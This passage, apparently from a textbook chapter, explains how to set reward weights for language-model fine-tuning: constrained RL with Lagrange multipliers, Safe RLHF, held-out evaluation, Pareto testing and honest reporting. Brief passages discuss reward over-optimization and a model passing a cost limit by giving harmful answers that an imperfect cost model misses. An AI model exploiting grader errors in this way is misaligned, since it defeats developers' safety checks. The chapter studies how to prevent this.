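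The judgement is easier with a front than with reward weights because the developer compares results instead of coefficients. In the factuality study, the choice between the main model and the most detailed one depends mostly on whether 15 more correct claims per answer are worth a lower win rate. They might be for a research tool but not for a general assistant. A developer of either could also set a minimum win rate and then choose the most detailed model that meets it.

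## Constraints in place of weights

A developer who picks the most detailed model with a win rate of at least 50% treats helpfulness as a requirement and maximizes detail within that limit. The developer can also build this rule into training, which is called constrained reinforcement learning. The developer sets a threshold, and the training procedure searches for a weight that meets it.

### From a threshold to a weight

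Let J₁ be the model's average score on the objective to maximize, and J₂ its average score on an objective with a threshold d. The constrained problem is

maximize J₁, subject to J₂ ≥ d

The Lagrangian, a standard tool of constrained optimization, turns this into a single number to maximize:

L = J₁ + ν·(J₂ − d), with ν ≥ 0

Training adjusts the model to maximize L, while a separate step adjusts the multiplier ν to minimize it. If a model misses the threshold, J₂ − d is negative, so increasing ν lowers L without limit. If a model exceeds the threshold, L is lowest at ν = 0, where it equals J₁. The model with the highest L under the least favourable ν is therefore the one with the highest J₁ among those that meet the threshold.

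L changes with ν at the rate J₂ − d, so lowering L means moving ν in the opposite direction:

new ν = max(0, ν + η·(d − J₂))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier grows while the model scores below the threshold and shrinks while it scores above it.

As an invented example, suppose a model whose answers contain x correct claims has a precision of (90 − x²/40)%. The developer wants as many correct claims as possible with a precision of at least 80%. For a given ν, the Lagrangian is x + ν·(90 − x²/40 − 80), which is largest at x = 20/ν. The table starts from ν = 0.5, uses η = 0.02, and assumes that training finds the best x before each update.

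| Update | ν | Correct claims | Precision | Change in ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 40.0 | 50.0% | +0.600 |
| 2 | 1.100 | 18.2 | 81.7% | −0.035 |
| 3 | 1.065 | 18.8 | 81.2% | −0.024 |
| 4 | 1.042 | 19.2 | 80.8% | −0.016 |

Further updates bring ν to 1, where the answers contain 20 correct claims and precision is exactly 80%. The term −ν·d is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answers training reinforces. At the solution, the model is therefore training on an ordinary weighted sum in which one point of precision is worth one correct claim. A developer who had guessed that weight would have got the same model. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe fixed weights as this procedure with the multiplier's step size set to zero.

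The final multiplier also shows how much loosening the requirement would increase the number of correct claims. With ν at 1, lowering the threshold by one point would allow about one more correct claim per answer.

The threshold can stay the same when a better model changes the right weight. Suppose the developer trains a model with a precision of 95 − x²/40 percent. The same threshold gives 24.5 correct claims, and the multiplier settles at about 0.82. Keeping the old weight of 1 would give 20 claims at 85% precision, which is 4.5 fewer claims and more precision than the developer asked for.

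### When no fixed weight matches the threshold

In the example, each extra claim lowers precision more than the one before, so every point on the trade-off curve has a matching weight. If a trade-off curve has a hollow, no weight selects the points in it, and the best solution under a threshold may be one of those points. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of minimizing cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x ≈ 0.52, where the cosine is 0.87. Minimizing cos(x) + c·sin(x) doesn't give this answer for any c. With c below 1 the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and with c above 1 it is at x = 0, where the cosine is higher than necessary.

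Simple multiplier updates do not converge on this problem either. The researchers found the right answer at every limit they tested, but only after damping the updates with a controller that responds to both current and past violations.

A language model can fill a hollow in its average scores by choosing at random between two behaviours, such as thorough and terse answers. Training may reach such a mixture only on average, by swinging between the two behaviours. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the usual guarantees for multiplier methods apply to an average over the training run, and that averaging the parameters of a large model is not feasible. The developer releases one model, usually the last, which may miss the threshold. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with an update rule intended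 to make the final model converge.

Some thresholds are impossible to meet. In the invented example, precision never exceeds 90%. If the developer required 95%, the multiplier would rise by at least 0.1 at every update, and the answers would keep getting shorter until almost nothing was left. Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating a multiplier that never stops growing as a warning that no model can satisfy the constraint. A developer can also cap the multiplier, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, but training can then end without warning that the threshold is still unmet.

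Even with a reachable threshold, the multiplier may not settle if it changes too fast. In the example, a step size above 0.1 would keep ν from settling at 1. Real training adds noise, because the algorithm estimates J₂ from a small batch of answers at each step. Damping helps but adds settings that the developer has to tune.

### Safe RLHF and limits on over-optimization

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied constrained training to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models. Annotators ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. From these judgements the researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, with zero cost marking the boundary between safe and unsafe. They wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning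 cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost and used a multiplier to set its weight.

They applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added these to the training prompts. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters found the final model more helpful than the original. The prompts, the preference data and the limit all changed between rounds, so these figures do not show how much the constraint contributed.

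In a more informative comparison, the researchers subtracted the cost from the reward using seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models' answers with the original model's. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the objectives better, but the improvements were smaller than with the constrained method. A weight between those tested might have done better, but finding it would have taken more training runs.

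In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used thresholds for a different purpose. Raising a reward component past some level makes the answers worse. The researchers called this level a proxy point and used constraints to bring each component up to its proxy point but not beyond.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward component measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the intent matched, for instance whether both were questions. An average of other measures of the text's quality and variety served as a proxy for human judgement. When they trained on either component alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell. Because the components were correlated, the best combination of levels differed from the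 two separate peaks. A developer therefore can't find the thresholds by studying one component at a time.

The researchers tried several forms of the constrained problem. One keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring both reward components to reach their proxy points exactly. They report that the constrained approach improved evaluation performance. The multipliers replaced hand-picked weights, but finding the proxy points still required the evaluation score, measured either across many training runs or repeatedly within one.

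### Constrained methods since 2025

Safe RLHF trains a model to meet its cost limit but does not check afterwards whether the model does. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) added a safety margin by requiring the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the limit during training. They then run a statistical test on the finished model, using prompts kept out of training. If the model fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer may go back to the base model.

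The procedure, set to allow a 10% failure rate, returned no unsafe model in 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Thirty trials are just enough to support the promised rate, since with a true failure rate of 10%, all 30 would succeed only about 4% of the time. The researchers also trained a three-billion-parameter model once at each of five limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. The guarantee covers the cost model's average score on prompts like those in training. It would not hold if users began sending more harmful prompts or learned to rephrase them.

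*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts constraints to GRPO. It expresses a threshold as a rate, such as "at most 1% of answers may break this rule". This form of constraint comes from earlier work, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) presents it as a more direct way to specify behaviour. If the developer adds the components before normalizing them, GRPO divides by a standard deviation that depends on the multipliers, so raising one multiplier also changes the influence of the other components. Like GDPO, the constrained method normalizes each component before applying the multipliers.

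The multiplier then no longer sets a fixed exchange rate, and neither does a GDPO weight. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. But the threshold keeps its natural units, so a developer who cannot express a judgement as a GDPO weight may still be able to express it as a threshold.

Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers to school mathematics problems and constrained correctness and format. The table compares their results with those of GDPO, which uses fixed weights.

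| Model size (parameters) | GDPO: correct | GDPO: tokens | Constrained: correct | Constrained: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9% | 297 | 71.2% | 293 |
| 3 billion | 77.0% | 330 | 80.2% | 350 |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 127 | 88.7% | 257 |

The smallest model gained 8 points over that GDPO run at almost the same length, which is a real improvement. The largest gained 12 points, but its answers doubled in length, and a lower weight on brevity might have had a similar effect. An older constrained method with a critic was slightly more accurate at this size, at 89.1% correct, but used 328 tokens.

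The team also trained a three-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from images, and required 99% compliance with each of three safety rules. On test scenes with real images, the model missed all three thresholds, complying in 95.7%, 92.8% and 98.9% of cases. It still did much better overall than models with fixed weights. Its combined driving score was 0.774, compared with 0.651 before reinforcement learning and 0.623 with hand-tuned weights and the same normalization. The constraints helped the model improve, but reporting only the 99% requirement would have misled readers about how often it complied.

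*Faithful GRPO* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, also combines separate normalization with multipliers. It argues against fixed weights because they lead to one point on the Pareto front and cannot enforce a threshold.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* returns to a fixed coefficient but applies it only to violations. The penalty is zero when the average cost is within the limit and grows in proportion to any excess. In the invented example, subtracting c points for every point of precision below 80% gives exactly 20 correct claims for any c above 1, whereas an ordinary weighted sum does so only with a weight of exactly 1. The developer therefore needs a coefficient that is large enough, which is easier to find than an exact value.

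All these methods apply the threshold to the finished model or to averages during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is stricter and requires every version of the model that runs during training to meet the constraints. This matters if real users see the intermediate versions.

### Are thresholds easier to justify than weights?

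Ramirez and colleagues argue that a threshold, unlike a weight, has a meaning on its own. It is in the units of the quality it constrains, and anyone can check whether a model meets it. Lowering a threshold openly relaxes a requirement, so it is harder to mistake for routine tuning than lowering a weight.

They also argue that thresholds save training runs. In one experiment, a small classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 fixed weights over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used a multiplier instead, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid came that close. Accuracy with the multiplier was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They accept that a finer search would probably find a suitable weight. In another task, a network had to set half its parameters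 to zero, and finding an adequate weight took seven training runs. Updating the multiplier lengthened training by about 5% in the first task and under 2% in the second.

In their factuality study on language models, Chen and colleagues call their helpfulness component a guardrail against making the base model's answers worse. That sounds like a constraint, but they implemented it as a weight, and it would be hard to justify making a win over the reference answer worth exactly ten points of precision rather than five or twenty. A minimum win rate of 50% is easy to justify, because training should not make the model less helpful.

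The table shows which of the five weight settings each minimum win rate would select.

| Minimum win rate | If the developer maximizes correct claims | If the developer maximizes precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 (44.2 claims) | λ = 0.01, μ = 0 (74.5%) |
| 43% | λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 (44.2 claims) | λ = 0, μ = 0 (69.7%) |
| 50% | λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 (32.8 claims) | λ = 0, μ = 0.1 (68.1%) |
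| 52% | λ = 0, μ = 0.1 (29.0 claims) | λ = 0, μ = 0.1 (68.1%) |

At 50%, the threshold rules out three settings, including the most precise and the most detailed. The developer still has to choose between the other two by deciding whether to maximize correct claims or precision. Someone who cares about both needs a second threshold or a weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* uses both in its training objective, with multipliers for the objectives that have thresholds and ordinary preference weights for the rest.

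The choice is also sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 50% to 52% selects a setting with almost four fewer correct claims per answer, and the case for 50% depends on the case for comparing the model with its own base version. The setting with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1 has a measured win rate of 51.8%, with a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so its true win rate may be below 50%.

Precision has no equally natural threshold. A developer could demand 65% or 70%, but either number would be as arbitrary as a weight unless it came from a regulation, an existing product or evidence about what users can tolerate. The achievable precision also depends on the training setup. When Amatya and colleagues reran the method with a smaller budget, precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, about a tenth of the published gains. They probably could not have met a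 threshold based on the original results.

The cost limit of −3 in the later rounds of Safe RLHF is even harder to interpret. By the cost model's formula, an answer with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being harmful, but an average cost of −3 does not mean that 5% of answers are harmful. A limit stated as a rate, such as "at most 1% of answers may break this rule", is much clearer.

A threshold can also misstate what a developer wants. Applied strictly, a minimum win rate of 50% rules out a model at 49.9%, however accurate it is, and gives no credit for raising the win rate from 50% to 60%. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is more suitable for a preference with no clear cut-off. Thresholds are easier to defend than weights for helpfulness and safety, where a developer can often name a minimum acceptable level, but usually not for detail and brevity.

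### Tuned thresholds, imperfect graders and averages

A developer can tune a threshold on the test set as easily as a weight. Someone who tries minimum win rates of 43%, 50% and 52% and reports the best-looking result has searched over three settings. Moskovitz and colleagues derived their proxy points from the same kind of evaluation score that they used to judge the finished models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements their method. It likewise finds the threshold by plotting results against a "gold" model that stands in for the truth, and takes the most cautious value from several runs.

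Ramirez and colleagues would answer that a stated threshold is open to public challenge. This protects readers if the developer fixed the threshold, and gave a reason for it, before seeing the results. If the developer reports only the final threshold, readers can't tell whether it was set as a requirement or chosen to match the model that did best. A model can also pass a fixed threshold by luck. With a standard error of 1.3 points, a model with a true win rate of 49% has about a 22% chance of scoring above 50%.

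Another objection is that a constraint applies to the reward component and not to the quality it represents. Safe RLHF's cost models classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe, so a model can satisfy the cost limit partly by giving harmful answers that the cost model misses. The paper's best evidence of safety is therefore its human labels, which did not depend on the cost model. The high-confidence method has the same weakness, because its final test also uses the cost model. Constraints do have an advantage over fixed weights, because once the model meets the threshold with room to spare, the multiplier falls, and so does the incentive to exploit the grader's errors. The incentive to exploit errors in the objective being maximized does not fall in this way.

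Averages can also hide failures. If half of a model's answers have a cost of −8 and the other half a cost of +2, the average is −3 and the model meets Safe RLHF's later limit, although half its answers are unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) found this problem in practice, with about a third of the answers in each batch still unsafe at the end of training with Safe RLHF.

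The remedy in that paper is to replace every negative cost with zero before averaging, so very safe answers can't compensate for unsafe ones. With this change, only a few answers per batch remained unsafe. The conditioned rewards described earlier also apply a condition to each answer separately. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average.

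The same problem can affect one group of users. Suppose a model has a win rate of 52% on general questions and 35% on medical ones, and a tenth of the questions are medical. The average is 50.3%, so the model meets a 50% threshold while serving medical users badly. The developer can set a separate threshold for each group, with its own multiplier, and Ramirez and colleagues cite work that did this for 100 groups. But each group needs enough questions for a reliable estimate. The factuality study's 1,768 questions, split evenly among 100 groups, would leave about 18 per group, and a win rate measured on 18 questions has a standard error of about 12 points.

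## Choosing weights on held-out data

Whether developers use weights, Pareto fronts or thresholds, they still have to choose among trained models, and the data they use to choose can't give an unbiased score for the chosen model. The usual remedy is to hold out some data. New prompts alone are not enough, because weights can overfit to the mix of questions, the grader or the training setup as well as to the sample of prompts, and each of these requires holding out something different.

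| What the developer holds out | Overfitting it can reveal | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the same source | A lucky sample | A benchmark unlike real use, or a biased grader |
| Whole tasks | Weights that suit only one mix of questions | Biases of a grader that all the tasks share |
| A grader | Answers that match one grader's tastes | Biases that both graders share |
| A training setup, such as a model size or algorithm | Weights that work only in the original setup | Setups the developer never tries |

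When the developer divides the prompts into sets, all questions about the same person or document belong in the same set. If they are split between two sets, the second set is not really new.

### A protocol, step by step

A developer who wants to choose λ and μ for a factuality reward could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the objectives, the graders, the weight settings to try and the rule for choosing among them. The rule might be "the most correct claims among settings with a win rate of at least 50%".
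2. Divide the prompts into training, selection and test sets, remove near-duplicates across the sets, and put aside at least one whole task and one grader.
3. Train one model with each setting, using the same starting model and the same number of steps.
4. Score every model on the selection set, and keep the two or three settings that do best under the rule.
5. Train each finalist again with several new random seeds, score the new models on the selection set, and choose the setting with the best average.
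6. Fix everything that affects the final score, including which saved version of the model to release and how it generates answers.
7. Open the test set, the held-out task and the held-out grader once. Score the chosen model and the base model, and publish the results whatever they are.

In step 5, the developer should compare the finalists only on the new runs, because luck in the first runs helped decide which settings became finalists. Step 5 uses the same selection prompts, so any chance advantage from those prompts remains until step 7. With five settings, two finalists and three new seeds per finalist, the protocol takes 11 training runs instead of five.

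A developer who releases the best of the new runs has made one more selection. The test score is still a fair measure of that model, but the average over the seeds better predicts what someone else would get by training with the same reward weights.

If the test result is disappointing and the developer goes back to try other weights, the next final score needs new questions.

### Development and unseen suites

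Part of this protocol is already common. In the topic-guided summarization study, Li and colleagues chose their doubled topic weight on development data and reported results on separate test data. For each configuration, they averaged six scores from two independently trained models, each evaluated with three seeds. With only two training runs, the six scores are little evidence of how much another run would differ. The number of topics extracted from each document also affected results in preliminary experiments, so a full protocol would cover that choice as well as the weight.

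*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for post-training Llama models, goes further and holds out whole benchmarks. For each skill, the developers used some benchmarks to guide decisions about data, algorithms and hyperparameters, and did not look at scores on others during development. In mathematics, for example, they developed on MATH and GSM8K and held out DeepMind Mathematics. For open-ended instructions, they developed on AlpacaEval 2 and held out HREF, both of which measure win rates. They also searched their training data for benchmark questions and found non-trivial overlap in a few public datasets.

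Safety was the only skill without an unseen benchmark, and it also showed the clearest trade-off in post-training. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the average over all development benchmarks rose from 60.6 after the first stage of post-training to 65.1 after the last, while the safety score fell from 93.1 to 85.5. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. A few other scores fell too, including the smaller model's coding scores, but safety fell the most in both models.

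A successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), uses 43 tasks to evaluate base models and holds out four further benchmarks to guard against overfitting to the rest. One of these, BIG-Bench Hard, had been a development benchmark for Tülu 3, so methods carried over from that project may already have suited it, even if it played no part in the decisions made for Olmo 3. All four have checkable answers, so they wouldn't reveal a loss of helpfulness. A developer choosing reward weights needs at least one held-out benchmark for each objective.

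*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the same evaluation suite and states that the developers did not run the model on the held-out benchmarks before its release. Other developers could easily include such a statement. Without it, readers can't tell whether a benchmark was actually held out or only listed separately.

### Testing candidates from a Pareto front

A held-out score estimates how good a model is. A developer with a firm requirement, such as a maximum hallucination rate, may also want to limit the probability of choosing a model that violates it. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer and colleagues) rechecks a front on new data, which shows how far the front moves but doesn't limit that probability. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) adds a statistical test that limits it.

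The test starts by assuming that a model's true hallucination rate is above the limit α, and asks how surprising the observed rate would then be. The answer is a p-value, and a small one is evidence that the model meets the limit. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, give a simple formula for it. If the observed rate R̂ on n independent questions is below α, then

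p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²)

If R̂ is at or above α, p is 1. The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent values between 0 and 1 falls a given distance below its true mean.

Suppose the limit is 40% and the developer has 500 questions. A model that hallucinates on 33% of them has a p-value of exp(−2 × 500 × 0.07²), or about 0.007, so it passes at the 5% level. A model with an observed rate of 36% is also below the limit, but its p-value is exp(−1.6), or about 0.20, so it fails. To pass, a model can hallucinate on at most 172 of the 500 questions, or 34.4%.

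Hoeffding's inequality works for any score between 0 and 1, which makes it cautious. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that an exact binomial calculation is more sensitive for yes/no outcomes. It gives the model at 36% a p-value of about 0.037, which passes. The developer has to choose the test in advance, because switching after a failure would be another way of fitting the data.

Pareto Testing applies such a test to several candidates:

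1. Divide the data at random into two halves.
2. Score all the candidates on the first half and keep those on the Pareto front.
3. Calculate each remaining candidate's p-value on the first half, and order the candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest.
4. Test the candidates in that order on the second half, each at the 5% level, and stop at the first failure.
5. Choose among the candidates that passed, using the objectives that have no limit.

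In the invented example below, each half has 500 questions, the limit on hallucinations is 40%, and the developer wants as many correct claims as possible.

| Setting | Hallucination rate, first half | Correct claims, first half | Hallucination rate, second half | p-value, second half | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 22 | 32% | 0.002 | passes |
| B | 34% | 27 | 33% | 0.007 | passes |
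| C | 35% | 31 | 36% | 0.20 | fails |
| D | 38% | 38 | 34% | not calculated | not tested |

The developer would choose B, which gives more correct claims than A. Testing stopped before reaching D, which would have had a p-value of 0.03.

The developer can test every candidate at the full 5% level because testing stops at the first failure. The first candidate in the order whose true rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. If it fails, testing stops and no later candidate can pass wrongly. The argument requires an order that doesn't depend on the second half of the data, so the developer sets it with the first half.

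When there are several limits, a candidate's p-value is the largest of its p-values for the individual limits. A minimum can be tested as a maximum, since a win rate of at least 50% is a loss rate of at most 50%. Settings chosen by testing only one limit may break another. In a wireless network example, Farzaneh and Simeone chose settings that had to keep two kinds of delay within limits. When they tested only one limit, the chosen settings broke the other in 83% or 87% of runs, depending on which limit they tested.

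A simpler method, the Bonferroni correction, needs no split. With k candidates, each must pass at a significance level of 5% divided by k. This can also help a developer who has already compared settings on all the available questions. In the factuality study by Chen and colleagues, the main model won about 53.5% of comparisons when all 1,768 questions count equally. With five settings, the Bonferroni level is 0.01. For a win rate above 50%, Hoeffding's formula gives a p-value of 0.014, so the model narrowly fails, while the binomial calculation gives about 0.002, so it passes. Both results assume that the researchers tried only those five settings.

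Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested their method, Pareto Testing, on ways of making the language model BERT run faster, such as skipping some of its layers. They chose among 6,480 configurations on five text classification tasks, with a limit on the loss of accuracy. On one task, they repeated the selection on 100 random splits of the data. When they picked the configuration that needed the least compute among those that seemed to meet the limit, it broke the limit more often than the 10% they allowed. Pareto Testing and the other corrected methods stayed within 10%, and of these, Pareto Testing found the configurations that needed the least compute.

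### What the test guarantees

The 5% means that if the developer repeated the procedure many times with fresh data, at most 5% of the repetitions would approve any model whose true hallucination rate is above 40%. If no candidate passes, the developer has to relax the limit, gather more data or train better models. A developer who tests new models on the same second half loses the guarantee, because the earlier results have influenced the new candidates.

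Farzaneh and Simeone stress that the guarantee doesn't mean the chosen setting is the best one or performs equally well in all conditions. A good model can also fail the 500-question Hoeffding test. One with a true hallucination rate of 33% would pass only about 76% of the time, and one at 36% about 24%. The guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the test questions, and it applies to hallucinations as the grader counts them, so a model that people would reject can pass if the grader is lenient.

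The guarantee also applies to trained models, not to reward weights. Farzaneh and Simeone consider only settings that change how a finished model runs, because retraining a large model for every candidate costs too much. The calculation needs only scores, so it works equally well for models a developer has trained with different weights. But if someone else trains a new model with the weights of setting B, the guarantee doesn't cover that model.

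Any random mixture of approved models also meets the limits. A developer who wants a trade-off between A and B can therefore send some questions to each, though random mixing has the drawbacks described earlier.

### Test sets that answer many queries

A company that checks every update on the same internal benchmark will find it difficult to use a test set only once. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, warns that such a benchmark may become unreliable, but he expects attempts to restrict how analysts work to fail and favours controlling what they can learn from the test set.

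Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing held-out data can inflate the accuracy measured on it. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the examples equally into training and held-out sets, kept only attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%. Each check against the held-out set had given only a little information about its labels, but the checks together gave enough to fit them.

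Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The version below uses a selection set in place of the training data, which their theorem allows:

1. The developer submits a model and its score on the selection set.
2. The algorithm calculates the model's score on the hidden test set and compares the two.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, with some random noise added, the algorithm returns the selection score.
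4. If they differ by more, it returns the test score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose a model wins 56% of comparisons on the selection set and 54% on the test set. The developer gets back 56% and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the test score is 48% instead, the developer gets back a number near 48% and uses up one warning from a limited budget. Models that don't overfit use up little of this budget, so the test set can check a great many of them.

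The theorem's guarantee requires far more data than most language-model benchmarks contain. By its formula, answering 100 queries to within five points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten warnings, takes about 55 million questions. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and the weaker settings they used in their own experiment still prevented the overfitting. Thresholdout is therefore a sensible precaution for a benchmark of 500 questions, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that size.

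*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler mechanism for competitions. It announces a new score only if a submission beats the best score so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. It rounds announced scores to a multiple of the margin. With a margin of two points, submissions that score 52.3%, 52.9%, 54.6% and 54.1% would be announced as 52%, 52%, 54% and 54%. The developer learns that the third submission was a clear improvement, but not whether the second was slightly better than the first. The mechanism assumes that a researcher only cares whether a model beats the previous best, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle.

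Withholding small score differences makes the test set much harder to exploit. On an ordinary leaderboard, someone can submit random answers many times, keep the submissions that happen to score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. This can make the error in the leaderboard's best score grow with the square root of the number of submissions, whereas under the Ladder the error grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number. In a simulation of this attack with 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard's scores soon became badly misleading, while the Ladder's stayed close to the true accuracy.

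A second version of the Ladder sets the margin to the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best earlier one, calculated example by example, so nobody has to guess it. Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition and got almost the same rankings as the original leaderboard. That competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm in a competition like this.

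The Ladder suits reward weights less well because it needs a single score. The developer should fix one formula or one constrained rule in advance, to avoid the weakness that Allouah and Duchi found when records can count under several weightings. Both mechanisms also require another person or a program to hide the individual test results from the developer, and they protect only against overfitting to the sample of prompts.

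The seven-step protocol is simpler than either mechanism for a developer with five trained models. The mechanisms are more useful when an automated search proposes hundreds of rewards or when many teams share a benchmark for years.

### Is the extra work worth it?

Training runs are expensive, and the protocol more than doubles their number in the five-setting example. But most of its protection costs much less, because keeping a separate test set and using another grader require no further training. The evidence that tuning on test data often has mild effects suggests that a developer with little money can reasonably skip some precautions, as long as the settings are few and the test set is large.

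Farzaneh and Simeone mention stopping weak candidates early and choosing settings on smaller models as ways to reduce training. Early stopping is risky for reward weights because easy rewards tend to improve first, and using smaller models is risky because a weight that is safe at one model size may fail at another. Retraining only the shortlisted candidates at full length is probably a better use of a small budget.

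Splitting the data leaves fewer prompts for selection, which makes the choice of weights noisier. If two settings truly differ by two points in win rate and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them on 500 shared prompts identifies the better one about 81% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 1,700 prompts. But because the settings are so close, the possibility of choosing the worse one lowers the expected win rate by only about 0.4 points. Using all the data for selection would improve the choice slightly, but would leave none for an unbiased score of the chosen setting.

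Held-out tasks also become less useful over time. Developers publish results on them, other developers respond, and the questions end up in training data. Even a team that never looks at a benchmark may use a method that someone else tuned on it. A team can avoid this by writing some new questions after fixing the weights, or by running a trial with live users like the one used to test the customer-support agent.

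### When the preferences are uncertain

More data cannot help a developer who doesn't know how much precision a correct claim is worth. For that problem, the developer can compare the reward with people's judgements before training anything. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, studied a measure of this agreement. A person looks at pairs of behaviours and says which is better in each, and the reward function ranks the same pairs. The coefficient is

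TAC = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X the number that only the reward scores as ties, and Y the number that only the person does. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. With 12 agreements and three disagreements, it is 0.6. If the reward scored those three pairs as ties instead, it would be 0.89.

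Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preferences, and could check how their weights scored each clip. Six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change to the weights. Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents with each person's final weights. Agents from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the target in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other group (p = 0.042). The practitioners who saw the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower.

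The groups were very small. With five people, an average of 20% and the reported standard error of 20 points are possible only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. One more person with weights that worked would have doubled the group's average. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it saved little effort. The researchers therefore also developed a way to learn a reward directly from the preferences, which did at least as well as the standard method on three simulated tasks.

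The same idea could narrow the choice of λ in a factuality reward, although the study did not involve language models. In the earlier example about Ada Lovelace, the reward ranks the careful answer above the long one only when λ is below about 0.17. If most people prefer the careful answer, a λ of 0.5 ranks this pair wrongly, and the developer can learn this without a training run. A few hundred such pairs could rule out many values of λ.

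Weights can overfit these preferences too. Someone who adjusts eight weights to match 15 pairs may match them all by chance, so some pairs should be held out. High agreement on existing answers also doesn't show what training will do, because the model may find new high-reward answers that nobody has ranked. In this study, all the preferences came from one expert, who was also one of the researchers. A developer with many raters could calculate the coefficient for each group of users. If the groups favour different weights, the developer has to decide whose preferences to follow or offer more than one model.

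## Reporting the trade-offs honestly

A developer can choose weights carefully and still mislead readers by reporting results selectively. Suppose Chen and colleagues had published only the factuality setting with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0, and only its precision and number of correct claims. Both figures would have been accurate and impressive, but readers would not have learned that the model won just 36.9% of comparisons with the base model.

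An honest report lets readers work out what the developer gave up, how many alternatives the developer tried, and which data determined the choice. To do this, it needs seven items. For each item, the right-hand column gives the mistake a reader could make if it were missing.

| What to report | What a reader might wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|
| Every weight setting tried, with results on every objective | The gains cost nothing, and the first attempt produced them |
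| The scale and normalization of each reward component | A component with ten times the weight had ten times the influence |
| The selection data and the selection rule | The headline score comes from questions that played no part in the choice |
| The number of training runs and seeds, with the uncertainty | Another run with the same weights would do as well |
| The graders used in training and in evaluation | The answers improved, when they may only suit one grader better |
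| The reason for the chosen setting | The data alone favoured it |
| The main results under other weights | The conclusion holds for any reasonable weights |

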